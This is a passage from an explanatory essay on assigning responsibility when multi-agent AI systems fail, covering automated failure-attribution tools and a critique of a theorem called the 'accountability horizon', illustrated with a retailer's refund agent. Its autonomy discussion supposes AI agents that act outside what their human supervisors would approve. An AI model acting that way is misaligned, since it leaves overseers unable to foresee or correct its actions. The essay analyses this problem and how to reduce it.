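The five questions become harder to answer when several agents pass work to one another. For example, a photograph agent might misread a label, causing a policy agent to apply the wrong terms and a payment agent to underpay the customer. The error becomes visible two agents after it began, and the record may contain hundreds of steps. Researchers have developed *automated failure attribution*, in which software reads the record and identifies the agent and step at fault.

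The step at fault has more than one definition. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls an error *decisive* if correcting it and continuing from there would have turned the failure into a success. Several errors can meet this condition, and by convention the earliest is taken as the step at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a benchmark for failure-attribution methods, instead defines it as the step after which every feasible continuation fails.

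Blame can fall on different parties depending on which of the two definitions is used. In the coat case, the agent made the earliest decisive error when it failed to apply the right returns terms, because correcting that error would have led to a refund. But the wrong outcome became inevitable only around the time the reviewer approved the refusal, since the reviewer could have rejected it until then. A company that bought a tool without knowing which definition it used might blame its reviewers for errors that began with the agent, or the reverse.

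*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes *step accuracy*, the chance of identifying the right step, from *agent accuracy*, the chance of identifying the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve, because one agent may take many steps. Suppose a record has 50 steps, the refund agent took 40 of them, and the error is equally likely to be at any step. A tool that always named the refund agent would have an agent accuracy of 80%, while one that picked a step at random would have a step accuracy of 2%.

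These tools are not yet reliable enough to settle who or what was at fault. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a new method based on how steps depend on one another, finds that existing methods rely heavily on a language model's own reasoning, often give shallow answers and do worse on long records. Investigators most need help with long records. The retailer could still use a tool to suggest which steps to read first. It could judge how far to trust the tool by planting known errors in a test system and counting how often the tool finds them.

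Even a perfect tool would answer only the first of the five questions. It searches the steps in the record, so it cannot identify the engineer who left the returns period out of the instructions months earlier, or the manager who never assigned anyone to check them. For the five jackets, it would find five payments that each complied with the rules.

### The Accountability Horizon

A more fundamental objection is that some failures have no proper owner. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that when people and highly autonomous agents influence each other, it can be mathematically impossible to divide responsibility among them acceptably. They criticize existing guidance, including IMDA's framework, for assuming that good design can always make people accountable.

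Their proof begins with four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- **Attributability:** only those who helped cause the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome given their action and what they knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must be more than negligible.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

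The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. The refund agent and a reviewer form such a loop if the agent revises its proposals after the reviewer rejects them. Each AI agent's *compound autonomy* is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what a person would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, and *n* the number of people and AI agents in the smallest loop.

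The argument then has three steps. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can have a share. Because part of each agent's behaviour is hidden from the others, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, and this limits each share. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever:

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon. For one agent and one reviewer, it is 0.5. If the agent's two scores were 0.9 and 0.8, its compound autonomy would be 0.72. Each party could have at most 0.28 of the responsibility, so at least 0.44 would belong to nobody. More oversight or better records would not help unless they also reduced the agent's autonomy.

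The arithmetic follows from the conditions, but the foreseeability bound is much too strict. Suppose two warehouse workers stack a pallet badly, each knowing it has a 1% chance of falling and hurting someone. If it does, the bound limits each worker to 1% of the responsibility and leaves 98% unallocated. Most people would hold both workers responsible because they knowingly took the risk. The impossibility also arises in ordinary accidents that involve no AI, so autonomous agents cannot be its main cause.

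Completeness is also questionable, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves discuss, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. Similarly, two people can each owe a full explanation.

The theorem also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop influences. In the retailer's case, the head of customer service can pause the agent or change its limits, and so has some influence over every refund. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their predictions on 3,000 synthetic groups of people and agents, so the results cannot show whether real companies fit the model.

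The theorem is more persuasive about blame than about accountability. If the refund agent and a reviewer revised a proposal together ten times and produced a bad result that neither could have predicted, it might be unfair to blame the reviewer for all of it. But the head of customer service agreed before launch to answer for that class of refunds, and that duty holds even if nobody foresaw the mistake.

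Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend holding groups accountable above the horizon, but the retailer could also try to stay below it. Limiting the agent to actions that people have approved reduces one of its autonomy scores, and giving the reviewer the same evidence as the agent should reduce the other. Neither step changes the position of a customer wrongly refused a refund, who can claim against the retailer, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, however the retailer's staff divide the blame.
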